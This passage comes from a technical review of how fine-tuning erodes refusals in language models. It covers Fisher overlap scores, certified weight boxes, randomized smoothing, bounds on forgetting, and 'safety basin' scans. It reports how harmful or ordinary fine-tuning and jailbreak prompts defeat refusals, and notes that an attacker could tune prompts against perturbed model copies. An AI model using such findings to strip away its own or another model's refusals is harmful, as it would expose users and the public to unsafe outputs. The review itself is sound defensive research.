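| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Mathematics, random 100 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
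| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

To see whether geometry could explain these scores, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score for each weight matrix, ΔθᵀFΔθ, which is twice the quadratic estimate. They built F from gradients on 100 safe completions and, to reduce computation, used a random projection to compress each matrix's millions of dimensions to 4,096. The eigenvalues fell off steeply, as the first part of the condition requires, although the limit of 100 examples applies here too.

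Under full fine-tuning, the harmful dataset and the two bad-advice datasets had clearly higher overlap scores than the ordinary datasets, but the selected Alpaca examples did not. This exception matters because the selected and random Alpaca samples, which have the same size, source and format, are the experiment's most demanding comparison. On LLaMA, the selected examples raised the harmfulness score to 3.70, and the random ones only to 1.76. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of tasks in Alpaca may have hidden the difference in overlap.

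The ordinary datasets weren't all safe, either. Full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems took Qwen from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.68 from the selected Alpaca examples. If a low overlap score marks mathematics as safe, the score reflects the dataset's label more than the model's behavior after fine-tuning.

For LoRA, the overlap score showed no such clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, making a Fisher matrix computed before the update less reliable. This is a serious gap because developers often fine-tune with LoRA. Harmfulness scores also differed a lot between the two methods. On LLaMA, the selected Alpaca examples had almost no effect on harmfulness with LoRA and a large effect with full fine-tuning, though the LoRA runs made three passes over the data and the full runs made one.

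### How much the theory establishes

The experiments tested the low-rank condition and the overlap score, but not the theory's distinctive mechanism. Springer and colleagues did not measure the coupling γ because they thought calculating the second derivatives would take too much computation. Checking the condition requires only the product Hg, which takes much less computation than the whole Hessian, so a direct test may be possible. Until someone runs one, we don't know how often ordinary fine-tuning satisfies the third part of the condition.

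The overlap score doesn't fill that gap, because its formula contains the finished update. A developer can calculate it before running any safety tests, but only after training. By then, the developer can also run the 520 requests, which measures the behavior directly.

The fourth-power law is also harder to apply than it looks. It holds only up to some unspecified training time, and it gives no useful bound at the start, since ½γt² − εt is negative until t passes 2ε/γ. The proof also subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t (0.001 versus 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the error could cancel the whole bound in the period the law is meant to describe. If the initial direction has exactly no first-order effect on the safety outputs, the t³ term disappears and t⁴ is the right order. But the outputs can then curve in response to the initial movement, which adds another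 effect of the same order that might strengthen or offset the drift.

Springer and colleagues use the law to explain the sudden safety failures that other researchers have seen. They could be right, but there is a simpler explanation based on margins. Even if fine-tuning lowers a refusal's margin at a steady rate, the answer under greedy decoding changes all at once, so a sudden failure is consistent with both explanations.

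Guo and colleagues also found that safety training made the model flatter on safety prompts, lowering the largest eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers, which complicates the view that safety lies in sharp directions. Some of this flattening probably reflects the model's confidence, since the gradient of a refusal's log-probability shrinks toward zero as the refusal becomes near certain. Yet fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples raised the attack success rate from almost zero to as much as 85.7%, while curvature rose again in the last layers. A developer who measured curvature only on the aligned model could easily have mistaken the flat region for a safe one.

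### The rescaling objection

An older problem with treating sharpness as a property of a model is that two networks can compute exactly the same function and have very different curvature, as Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by w₂. Changing the weights from w₁ = w₂ = 1 to w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 leaves the output the same for every input. But it makes the output ten times as sensitive to w₂, and the curvature of the loss in that direction 100 times as high. Dinh and colleagues proved that for networks with one hidden ReLU layer, this kind of rescaling can make the largest curvature of the loss at a minimum arbitrarily high, as long as the curvature there wasn't already zero in every direction.

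In a transformer, attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so multiplying one matrix by 10 and dividing the other by 10 doesn't change the scores. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Frechet Averages* (2026) describes a larger family of such symmetries in attention heads and another family in the two thin matrices of a LoRA update.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, reply that the inconsistency comes from leaving out the rule for measuring distance. If we state that rule and convert it along with the weights, the results agree. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) gives the conversion for the Fisher matrix. In the two-weight network, raising w₂ by 0.01 before the rescaling corresponds to raising it by 0.001 afterwards. Both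 changes move the output by 0.01, so ΔθᵀFΔθ is the same for both.

The objection therefore doesn't affect the quadratic estimate for a particular update, but it undermines any claim that relies on plain length or angle, such as how sharp the sharpest direction is or whether an update counts as short. This includes the factor of 8,400, because rescaling the weights changes what a random step is. The orthogonality in Springer and colleagues' condition also depends on the scaling. This dependence is appropriate because ordinary gradient descent takes a different path after rescaling, so a theory about its path should give a different answer.

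Other researchers have responded by trying to make a single sharpness number usable. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) combines the curvature with the size of the weights. For w₂ in the example, curvature times squared weight is 1 × 1² = 1 before the rescaling and 100 × 0.1² = 1 after it. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats all the weight settings connected by a symmetry as a single point and measures flatness between those points. Lintilhac and Shaikh keep ordinary sharpness but add a penalty on the weight norm, because simple rescalings that reduce one often increase the other.

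Correcting for scale hasn't made sharpness a dependable predictor, however. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested scale-corrected measures, mostly on transformers, as predictors of accuracy on new data. Sharpness correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate than with accuracy, and in several cases sharper models did better on unfamiliar data. Accuracy on new data isn't the same as keeping refusals after an update, so a developer would need evidence that a model's overall sharpness predicts lost refusals before using it to judge how fragile they are.

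## Certificates computed before an update

A certificate is a statement, computed before an update, that guarantees a property of the updated model or bounds the chance of losing it, under stated assumptions. For example, a certificate might guarantee that a model will still refuse at least 90 of 100 listed requests after any update that changes no weight by more than 0.001. A certificate has to establish in advance how far from the current weights it applies, which curvature measured at those weights doesn't show.

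It is difficult to compute a certificate that covers the updates developers want to make. A certificate that covers only an update of zero is easy to produce but worthless, because the model doesn't change. Researchers have tried certifying a whole region of weight space, certifying an average over noisy copies of the model, and bounding the risk of one planned fine-tuning run.

### Certified regions of weight space

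Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a region around the current weights in which every possible model passes a chosen test. They call it a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set T of weight settings that contains θ₀ and satisfies

average of φ(θ, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ in T

Here φ scores a model with weights θ on an input x whose correct answer is y, and lower scores are better. To protect refusals, φ could be 1 when the model complies with a harmful request and 0 when it refuses. Setting δ to 0.05 would then keep the attack success rate at or below 5% everywhere in T.

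The guarantee holds regardless of the training data or algorithm. Someone could fine-tune the model on deliberately harmful examples, and it would still pass as long as its weights stayed in T. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers could enforce this limit there, but it couldn't enforce it on people who download the weights.

In practice T is a box, which means that each weight has its own lower and upper limit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues check a box by interval bound propagation. Instead of passing single numbers through the network, they pass ranges that contain every value the box allows. To multiply two ranges, they write each as a center plus or minus a radius:

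(m ± r) × (n ± s) lies within mn ± (|m|s + |n|r + rs)

Suppose a network has one input, fixed at 1, and one hidden unit, which multiplies the input by a weight of 1. The refusal score is 2 times the hidden unit and the compliance score is 1 times the hidden unit, so refusal leads by a margin of 1. If each of the three weights moves by up to 0.1, the hidden unit stays between 0.9 and 1.1. The refusal score stays within 2 ± (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.01), so it is at least 1.69, and the compliance score stays within 1 ± 0.21, so it is at most 1.21. The margin is therefore at least 0.48, and every network within these weight ranges refuses.

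The true worst case is milder because the hidden unit can't have two values at once. The interval calculation uses a value near 0.9 for the low refusal score and 1.1 for the high compliance score. When both scores use the same value, the margin never falls below (1.9 − 1.1) × 0.9 = 0.72. If each weight can move by 0.2, the interval calculation gives a margin of −0.08 and provides no certificate, although every network in that range still has a margin of at least 0.48.

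The intervals get wider with depth. Suppose each unit in a layer sums 4,096 inputs with weights of ±1/64. If every input can be off by 0.001, the interval has to cover the case where all 4,096 errors push the output the same way, which puts it off by 0.064. Independent errors would mostly cancel and leave it off by about 0.001. Three such layers multiply the interval's width by 64³, or about 262,000, so the limits on the earliest weights have to be extremely tight. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network can end up effectively frozen, with room to learn only in the last ones.

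### Finding a large box and staying inside it

A larger box gives later training more room, so the algorithm looks for the largest one that passes. It works with the expression

size of the box + λ × (δ − interval bound on the average of φ)

and alternates between two steps. One adjusts the limits on the weights to increase the expression. The other raises λ, the price of breaking the requirement, when the box fails the test, and lowers it when the box passes. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the correct answer instead. A final calculation then checks the finished box against the real requirement.

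As the search went on, it mainly widened the limits on weights that hardly affect the output. Boxes from early in the search left more room to learn the next task than the largest box did, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save several boxes along the way, certify each one, and let later training use the one that suits it best.

Keeping an update inside the box is easy. If the limits for a weight are 0.9 and 1.1 and training moves it to 1.25, the algorithm resets it to 1.1. Protecting several tasks at once requires keeping the weights in the overlap of several boxes, which can only shrink as tasks are added.

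The requirement concerns an average over every possible input, but a developer can check only a sample. For a score between 0 and 1 and a random sample of N inputs, subtracting √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) from the sample average gives a lower bound on the true average that holds with probability at least 1 − β. With the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and 99% confidence, the amount subtracted is about 0.067. If a box preserves 95% of refusals on the sample, the guarantee is therefore about 88% on requests drawn at random from the same source. It doesn't cover prompts written to get around refusals, because attackers don't choose those at random. The sample also has to be separate from the one used in the search, because the box was fitted to those examples.

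### Tests on small networks and classifiers

On Split-MNIST, a small image network learned the ten handwritten digits two at a time, while boxes protected its accuracy on the pairs it already knew. Over 100 runs, its average accuracy was competitive with that of standard methods for reducing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. But a box could leave little room to learn. When the network had to choose among all the digits seen so far, an ordinary box allowed only 20% accuracy on the second pair. Given a sample of the second pair in advance, the researchers froze the 82.5% of weights that mattered least for it and searched for a box over the rest, which raised accuracy on that pair to 73%. The guarantee for the first pair still held for any training data, because the sample affected only which weights were free to move.

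The computing time was modest for a network of this size. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds to search for the box, while ordinary training took 16 seconds.

For Split-CIFAR, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the researchers trained every layer of a pre-trained image network on the first task, then changed only the final layer. The results were similar overall. In the version where the question stays the same but the kinds of images change, the guaranteed accuracy was lower than what methods without guarantees achieved, which is normal for a worst-case figure.

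In the language-model experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze the language model and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text, to recognize hate speech in one dataset. They then retrained the classifier on each of five other datasets, keeping its weights inside a certified box. Across five embedding models, the box guaranteed a meaningful level of accuracy on the first dataset, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new one. A similar experiment on sentiment in several languages also produced useful guarantees.

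A classifier built on a frozen model is the easiest case for interval arithmetic. Its inputs don't depend on any weight that changes, and each output has its own weights, so the method gives the exact worst case for a single text. The classifier also has only a few thousand weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present their results as evidence that formal guarantees can work in real language-model systems, and the results do show this for a content filter built on a frozen model. But fine-tuning a chat model changes matrices in dozens of layers, where the intervals would widen enormously, and nobody has yet shown that a box of useful size exists for such a model.

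### Smoothing over random weight noise

Chen and colleagues avoid passing anything through the layers. They use randomized smoothing, which other researchers developed to protect image classifiers against small changes to an image. Instead of running the model with weights θ, its operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and runs the result. Let p be the average safety score of these noisy models, on a scale from 0 to 1. After any update Δθ, their average score is at least

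Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖/σ)

Here ‖Δθ‖ is the L2 norm of the update, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The formula is the standard one for image classifiers, with weights in place of pixels.

The noisy models form a cloud in weight space, and an update shifts the whole cloud by ‖Δθ‖. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the average score can't change much. The formula gives the worst case, in which a flat boundary perpendicular to the update separates safe models from unsafe ones and the update points toward the unsafe side. The formula depends on the network only through p, so depth and attention layers don't loosen this bound, although they do loosen bounds based on Lipschitz products.

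Chen and colleagues also give a simpler but looser bound, under which the average score falls by at most ‖Δθ‖/(σ√(2π)). For σ = 0.01, the average score has a Lipschitz constant of about 40 in the weights, for a model of any architecture.

A constant of forty is far smaller than the constants from multiplying layer norms, but it is still far too large for a useful guarantee. Noise with σ = 0.01 has a length of about 870 in Qwen2.5-7B, counting all 7.6 billion weights. If 99% of answers from the noisy models are safe, the guarantee falls to 91% for an update of length 0.01, to one half at about 0.023, and to 0.4% at 0.05. The update that reduces the guarantee to one half is therefore about 37,000 times shorter than noise that leaves 99% of answers safe.

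Even storing the weights in a different number format can move the model further than this. Rounding a weight of about 0.02 from 32 bits to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, typically shifts it by about 0.000035. If all 7.6 billion weights shifted by that much, the total distance would be about 3, more than a hundred times the length at which the guarantee falls to one half.

Chen and colleagues' own example uses less noise, σ = 0.003, and an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench. If the score is 0.9, the guarantee falls to one half when the weight change reaches a length of 0.0038.

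More thorough sampling helps only a little. Chen and colleagues estimate p by sampling 100,000 times and taking the lower end of a 99% confidence interval. If all 100,000 answers were safe, that lower end would be about 0.99995, which with σ = 0.01 would move the halfway point only from 0.023 to 0.039.

More noise would proportionally increase the length of the weight change that the guarantee covers, but only if the model still worked. With p = 0.99, σ would have to be 0.43 for the guarantee to be one half at a length of 1, and that much noise would overwhelm weights of a few hundredths. Other abilities may fail at much lower noise. In one of Chen and colleagues' scans, the coding score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at noise of 0.003 per weight and to zero at 0.006. A model smoothed at σ = 0.01 might therefore be safe on AdvBench but unable to write code.

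The guarantee also applies only to the average over noisy models, while developers normally deploy a single model without noise. That model could fail even if almost all the noisy models around it were safe. Chen and colleagues offer a theorem for a single noisy model, but it requires a Lipschitz constant for the unsmoothed safety score. Under greedy decoding, a score that counts each answer as safe or unsafe changes in jumps, so it has no such constant.

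They suggest training models to tolerate more noise. They trained a language model of 127 million weights with noise of 0.01 added at each step, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. It lost less of its earlier ability than models trained with other optimizers. The experimental result is encouraging, but the theorem can explain it only if the fine-tuning moved the weights by at most a few hundredths in total.

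### The risk of one planned run

A developer often knows more about an update than its maximum length. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) fix the training data, learning rate and number of steps in advance, so only the order of the training examples varies between runs. They then bound the probability that a run makes the model forget a particular fact.

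The experiments used LoRA to fine-tune models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights, for 40 steps in most studies and 80 in one. Each fact had four possible answers, and its margin compared the correct answer with the strongest wrong one. Margins were checked every ten steps, and a fact counted as forgotten if its margin was below zero at any check. In some experiments, the model first learned facts about invented entities and was then trained on new ones. Other experiments protected true facts the model already knew while training it on false statements about other subjects.

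To see how sensitive each fact was, Su and Zhang made one reference run and then replayed it many times. In each replay, they nudged the weights by 0.02 along one of eight directions, chosen from the gradients of the margins, and measured the margins later in the run. If nudging forward leaves a margin at 0.72 and nudging backward leaves it at 0.70, the response coefficient is the 0.02 difference in margin divided by the 0.04 between the two nudged positions, or 0.5 per unit of movement.

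These coefficients predicted the effects of new nudges well. At the lowest learning rate, the correlation between predicted and measured margin changes was 0.974 to 0.998 in all 15 validation runs. This accuracy depended on the choice of directions. With random directions, the correlation was only 0.057, and the nudges affected the margins less than rounding noise in the computation did.

### Why accurate local predictions still failed

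Su and Zhang registered five predictions about forgetting before testing them on new data, and all five failed. One used changes in the response coefficients to rank facts by how badly the model of forgetting would predict them. The ranking had a rank correlation with the actual errors of 0.639 on the first set of facts and 0.075 on a new set.

They attribute the problem to how far the weights moved. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, they had validated the coefficients for movements of up to 0.080. A typical margin was 0.71 and a typical response was 0.50 per unit, so forgetting a fact took a movement of about 1.4, which is 18 times the validated limit. The random part of a 40-step run alone moved the weights by about 0.77, so every run left the region in which the researchers had checked their predictions, whether or not the model forgot anything.

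No measurement inside the region, however precise, could have solved this. Su and Zhang prove that, for any region around the starting weights, two smooth systems can have the same values, the same random noise and the same derivatives up to any chosen order inside the region, yet differ by any chosen amount in the probability of a later event. One such pair uses a function that is exactly zero inside the region and rises smoothly outside it to push one system toward forgetting and the other away from it.

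The theorem concerns smooth systems in general, and trained language models may be much better behaved than the constructed pair. But extrapolating from gradients or a Fisher matrix relies on that good behavior, which local measurements can't establish. Interval propagation doesn't rely on it, because it applies the network's formula to the whole box. For local models, a companion theorem bounds the error in a prediction about a run by the errors accumulated inside the tested region plus the probability of leaving it. In these experiments, that probability was close to one.

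### Bounding the chance of reaching zero

Su and Zhang therefore stopped trying to predict the whole course of a run and bounded the chance that a margin ever reaches a boundary just above zero. Their main bound comes from Freedman's inequality, a standard result about sums of random steps that average zero:

probability of forgetting ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

The distance a is the lowest margin in the reference run, minus 0.01. V is twice the estimated variance that the random order of examples adds to the margin over the run, with the doubling as a precaution. The constant c is the most that a single step's randomness can move the margin, and it is finite because the training procedure caps the length of each gradient.

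The bound includes the coefficient-change term R because a nudge early in training may affect a margin differently at step 20 than at step 40. The proof uses the final coefficients throughout, and R is the largest margin error this can cause. The bound applies only if R is smaller than a.

Suppose a = 0.7, V = 0.01 and c = 0.02. If R is 0.2, the probability of forgetting is at most about 0.00008. If R is 0.6, the bound is 0.63, which is too high to be useful. A simplified version of the bound that sets R to zero gives less than one in ten million in both cases.

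Su and Zhang certified a fact when its bound was below 0.05. They tested this in 112 conditions, each a different combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed, usually with 32 new runs. A bound failed if the model forgot some certified fact significantly more often than its bound. The percentages below exclude facts that the model had already forgotten in the reference run.

| Rule | Facts certified | Conditions with a failure | Times forgotten | Times allowed |
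|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified bound, R = 0 | 81.0% | 14 | 344 | 467.5 |
| Complete bound | 23.8% | 0 | 0 | 130.8 |
| All facts with R below a, at 5% risk each | 31.0% | 0 | 0 | 2,248.8 |

Overall, the model forgot certified facts less often than the simplified bound allows. But the failures were concentrated in 34 facts, all with R at least as large as a. The margins on those facts varied between runs by a median of 14.6 times the predicted amount. The model retained most facts with a large R in every run, so the complete bound is safe partly because it leaves uncertified many facts that were never at risk.

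The last row suggests that the probability formula adds little to comparing R with a. The formula's assumptions also often failed. For 59% of the facts with R below a, the margins varied more than even the doubled variance allows. The complete bound still held because nearly all the facts it certified were very far from the boundary. The bound's proof covers only the linear approximation, so its perfect record on a real model is an experimental finding.

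That record is partly retrospective, because Su and Zhang noticed the role of R after looking at part of the data. They then tested it in two preregistered studies with 43 new conditions. The complete bound held in all of them. The simplified bound failed on only three facts, too few to confirm that failures always occur where R is large. Success on old runs may not carry over to new ones, as happened with an earlier repair. That repair used the simplified bound only in conditions where most certified facts seemed far from the boundary. It had no failures in the earlier conditions, but on new starting states it failed in 6 of 71.

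The tests could also miss moderate errors. A fact certified at 5% counted as a failure only if the model forgot it in at least eight of the 32 runs. The zero in the table is stronger evidence, because it pools 34,256 pairs of a certified fact and a run.

### Cost and relevance to refusals

For a 40-step run, the probes take a median of 38 times the compute of an ordinary run, and for an 80-step run, 68 times. The number of training steps they require grows with the square of the run's length. A developer could instead repeat the fine-tuning 59 times. If the model never forgot the fact, this would show with 95% confidence, without any theory, that the risk of forgetting it is below 5%. Repeating the run takes more compute than the probes at 40 steps but less at 80. Both methods make sense only when many runs will start from the same model, for example when a company adapts it for many customers.

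Coverage was also uneven. The complete bound certified 39% of the facts for Qwen3-14B on invented entities, but only 3% for Qwen3-0.6B on real facts. The experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Under Adam, the margins stopped changing in proportion to the nudges after about ten steps.

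Su and Zhang tested factual recall but not refusals. One could define a margin between refusing and complying in the same way, but a safety guarantee would have to cover many prompts. If the chance of losing a refusal were bounded at 5% for each of the 520 AdvBench requests, the model could still lose 26 refusals on average. To keep the chance of losing any refusal below 5%, the 520 bounds would have to add up to no more than 0.05, or about 0.0001 each.

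### A conditional bound on refusals

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) state a bound directly for refusals in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*. They study models that improve by training on self-generated tasks. In their experiments, 500 steps of this training reduced refusal rates from 96–99% to roughly 70–75%.

To prevent this, the method decomposes the model's internal activity into many features and selects the ones that contribute most to refusals. These features, called the safety circuit, make up less than 2% of the total. Training then includes a penalty, the anchor loss, which grows as the circuit's activity on a set of reference prompts moves away from its original values. With the penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95%.

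Liu and colleagues' theorem limits the change in the average probability of refusal to C√ε if the anchor loss is at most ε. This turns a measurement of the model's internal activity into a bound on behavior, but the bound depends heavily on the constant C. If C were 1, keeping the change below 5 percentage points would require an anchor loss below 0.0025. If C were 100, the loss would have to be below 0.00000025. The paper gives no value for C, so a developer can't turn a measured loss into a guaranteed refusal rate. The developer also learns ε only during training, so the theorem can certify an update in advance only if something else guarantees that the loss will stay low.

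The theorem assumes that the features' activity is bounded and changes at a limited rate as the weights change. Liu and colleagues present the circuit's role in refusals as an experimental finding rather than a premise, but their proof writes the probability of refusal as approximately a function of the circuit's features alone. When they set all those features to zero in a small Llama model, it still refused 48.7% of harmful requests, down from 96.2%. Other features must therefore contribute to refusals, and an update could change those without moving any of the anchored ones.

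## Random and worst-case perturbations of the weights

Researchers can also sample the region around a model's weights. They change the weights by a known amount, rerun the safety test, and repeat this at many distances. Sampling proves nothing about the weight settings between the sampled points, but it works on ordinary chat models, for which nobody has yet certified a box of useful size.

### How to make a scan

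Peng and colleagues pick a direction by drawing a random number for every weight. Within each layer, they rescale the direction until it has the same L2 norm as the layer's own weights. They then test models with the weights

θ₀ + αd

where d is the rescaled direction and α runs from −0.5 to 0.5. An α of 0.1 or −0.1 is therefore a relative weight change of 10%, both in each layer and in the whole model.

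At each point, the altered model answers the first 80 harmful requests from AdvBench under greedy decoding, and a program searches the answers for refusal phrases. With 20 steps per line, neighboring points are about 5% of the weight norm apart, and scanning one direction requires around 1,600 answers. Scanning a plane, which combines two random directions, requires about 32,000.

How the noise is scaled affects how robust a model appears. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compares two kinds of noise on Pythia, a family of small open models. Absolute noise has the same typical size for every weight, while relative noise is proportional to each weight. The paper measures how much noise it takes to raise the loss by a set amount. More complex models mostly tolerated less relative noise, as expected. The pattern for absolute noise was less clear, probably because the weights change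 in size during training. A model can therefore appear robust to absolute noise just because its weights are large, and scaling the noise by layer removes much of this effect.

### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues scanned four chat models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. Near the original weights, the attack success rate stayed almost flat. Farther out, it rose abruptly to 100%, a change they compare to a step function. This flat region, the safety basin, also appeared when they used a different set of harmful requests and when they replaced the keyword search with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognize unsafe content. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version.

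In sample answers from near the edge of the basin, at α = −0.25, Llama 2 correctly solved a word problem about software spending but also began writing a guide to creating computer viruses. In the opposite direction, at α = 0.25, it refused the virus request but gave a confused answer to the word problem. At both ends of the scan it produced gibberish. A keyword search counts gibberish as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, so an attack success rate of 100% can mean that the model is either dangerous or useless. However, Llama 2 stayed fluent out to about 0.4, so some of the models outside the basin were both fluent and unsafe.

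The flatness also depends on the prompts. Peng and colleagues tested six prompts designed to defeat Llama 2's refusals. Four worked on the original model, but small random weight changes blocked many of these attacks. Six prompts is a small sample, though the result makes sense for attacks tuned to one exact set of weights. Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker could respond by tuning a prompt against several perturbed copies of the model at once.

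### The VISAGE score

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate), for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5

The average includes only points where the attack success rate is below 100%. They use three random directions per model because using more, up to eight, barely changed the result. A higher score is meant to indicate that a model will be safer after fine-tuning.

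| Model | Default system prompt | No system prompt | Llama 2's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None supplied | 81.10 | 90.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.32 | 80.68 | 85.32 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 | 73.69 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 77.37 | 73.56 | 81.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 74.11 | 20.78 | 85.66 |

A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Changing the older Mistral model's system prompt raised its VISAGE score from 21 to 86 without changing any weights, so the score measures the model and its prompt together.

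Leaving out the points at 100% also means the score measures the basin's depth much more than its width. Suppose one model refuses everything out to a 5% weight change, another does so out to 40%, and both comply with everything beyond that. Both would score 100. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work. A developer planning an update would more naturally want to know the width.

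The evidence that VISAGE predicts damage from fine-tuning comes from only two models. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Vicuna on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. On all 520 AdvBench requests, the attack success rates were 85.2%, 90.2% and 95.4% for Llama 2, and 89.2%, 94.0% and 96.7% for Vicuna. Llama 2 had the higher VISAGE score and a slightly lower attack success rate each time, though both models answered most harmful requests. But a random ranking of two models would be correct half the time, and the attack success rates before fine-tuning (0.2% for Llama 2 and 2.5% for Vicuna) already gave the same ranking.

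A later experiment got the opposite ranking. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) computed VISAGE over 100 random directions for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then fine-tuned both on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a dataset of harmless instructions and answers. Qwen started with the higher score, 78.5 against 67.7, but its attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7%, while Llama's rose from 3.2% to 9.8%. Qwen also ended up less safe in two further comparisons, in which they selected the training examples by gradient size. This is a poor result for a score meant to rank models before fine-tuning, although the two scores may not be strictly comparable because Bach and colleagues set the range of α separately for each model.

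The scans did detect damage after it had happened, but measuring the attack success rate directly takes far fewer answers. Qwen's score fell to 57.0 after training on the random examples and fell further in the run that harmed refusals more.

### Basins for other abilities, and a cliff

Peng and colleagues thought the basin shape was specific to safety. When they changed Llama 2's weights and tested it on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its scores changed gradually and unevenly. The abstract algebra score had a peak at a weight change of 20%.

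Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) also found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding in the first version of their paper, *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin, while the coding basin was narrower. In a Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin. In the revised version, renamed *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, they report basins in three models that process images as well as text. Safety again had a narrower basin than basic skills such as reading text in a picture.

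Larger models had wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion weights) had no recognizable basin, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

Chen and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the worst direction, meaning the weight change of a fixed length that raised the loss the most, and rescaled the change to that length after every step. This search may miss the true worst direction, which would be even more damaging. Every ability had already collapsed at the smallest distance plotted, so the plot doesn't show how short a destructive change can be.

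For the three fine-tuning directions, they scaled each update to the same lengths as the random noise. Another scan used gradients from two coding datasets, one of secure code and one of deliberately insecure code. Training on the insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score dropped at a much smaller distance along the insecure direction, while its general knowledge held up about equally well along both.

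Training settings seem to matter too. In the first version of the paper, the model lost every tested ability when its weights were moved in the direction of a short training run on harmful examples, and it answered only with phrases like "Sure, here is". In the revised version, its refusals collapsed but its other abilities survived. The learning rate listed for that run fell from 0.00005 to 0.000001 between the versions, which probably explains the difference.

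### Does pass/fail scoring create the basin?

Chen and colleagues argue that Peng and colleagues saw a gradual decline in capability because they scored the probabilities the model gave to answers, while a pass/fail test of finished answers produces a basin with a flat floor and a steep edge. When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood, its landscape was smooth too. The basin may therefore be an artifact of scoring.

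Random shifts in a refusal's margin could produce this pattern. Suppose a refusal has a margin of 5, and noise of 0.001 per weight shifts that margin up or down at random with a standard deviation of 1. If the shift grows in proportion to the noise, the chance of losing the refusal is below one in a million at 0.001, 0.6% at 0.002, 5% at 0.003 and 16% at 0.005. A pass/fail plot would look flat and then turn upward, even though the probability rises smoothly. But such shifts would never flip more than half of the refusals, so a rise to 100% also requires the noise to damage the model's ability to refuse at all.

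Chen and colleagues reply that the basin reflects a deeper stability of meaning. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack into a government database, then repeated the request with nine copies of the model that had noise added to their weights. They used greedy decoding, so only the noise could change the answer. Every copy refused, though the wording varied and one copy offered advice on cybersecurity instead.

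This rules out the simplest version of the artifact explanation, in which the noise is too weak to change any token. It doesn't rule out the version based on margins. The test used only one request, and every printed answer to it begins "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with", so the tokens that decided between refusing and complying stayed the same and only later tokens varied.

Pass/fail scoring is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether the model refuses, but the score can stay flat while refusal margins shrink. A likelihood scan on the same requests could show the model getting closer to complying before any refusal disappears, so it would be more useful as an early warning.

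### Harmless noise moves the weights farther than harmful training

If distance determined the damage, fine-tuning would have to move a model past the edge of its basin before it lost its refusals. Checking this requires knowing the basin's width, but Chen and colleagues give inconsistent figures for Qwen2.5-7B. They find that over 90% of directions leave the AdvBench score unchanged, which suggests a width of at least 0.01, and more than 65% of directions still do no harm at 0.02. But in their raw scan the safety score is constant only up to 0.001, and elsewhere they use 0.003 as the basin width.

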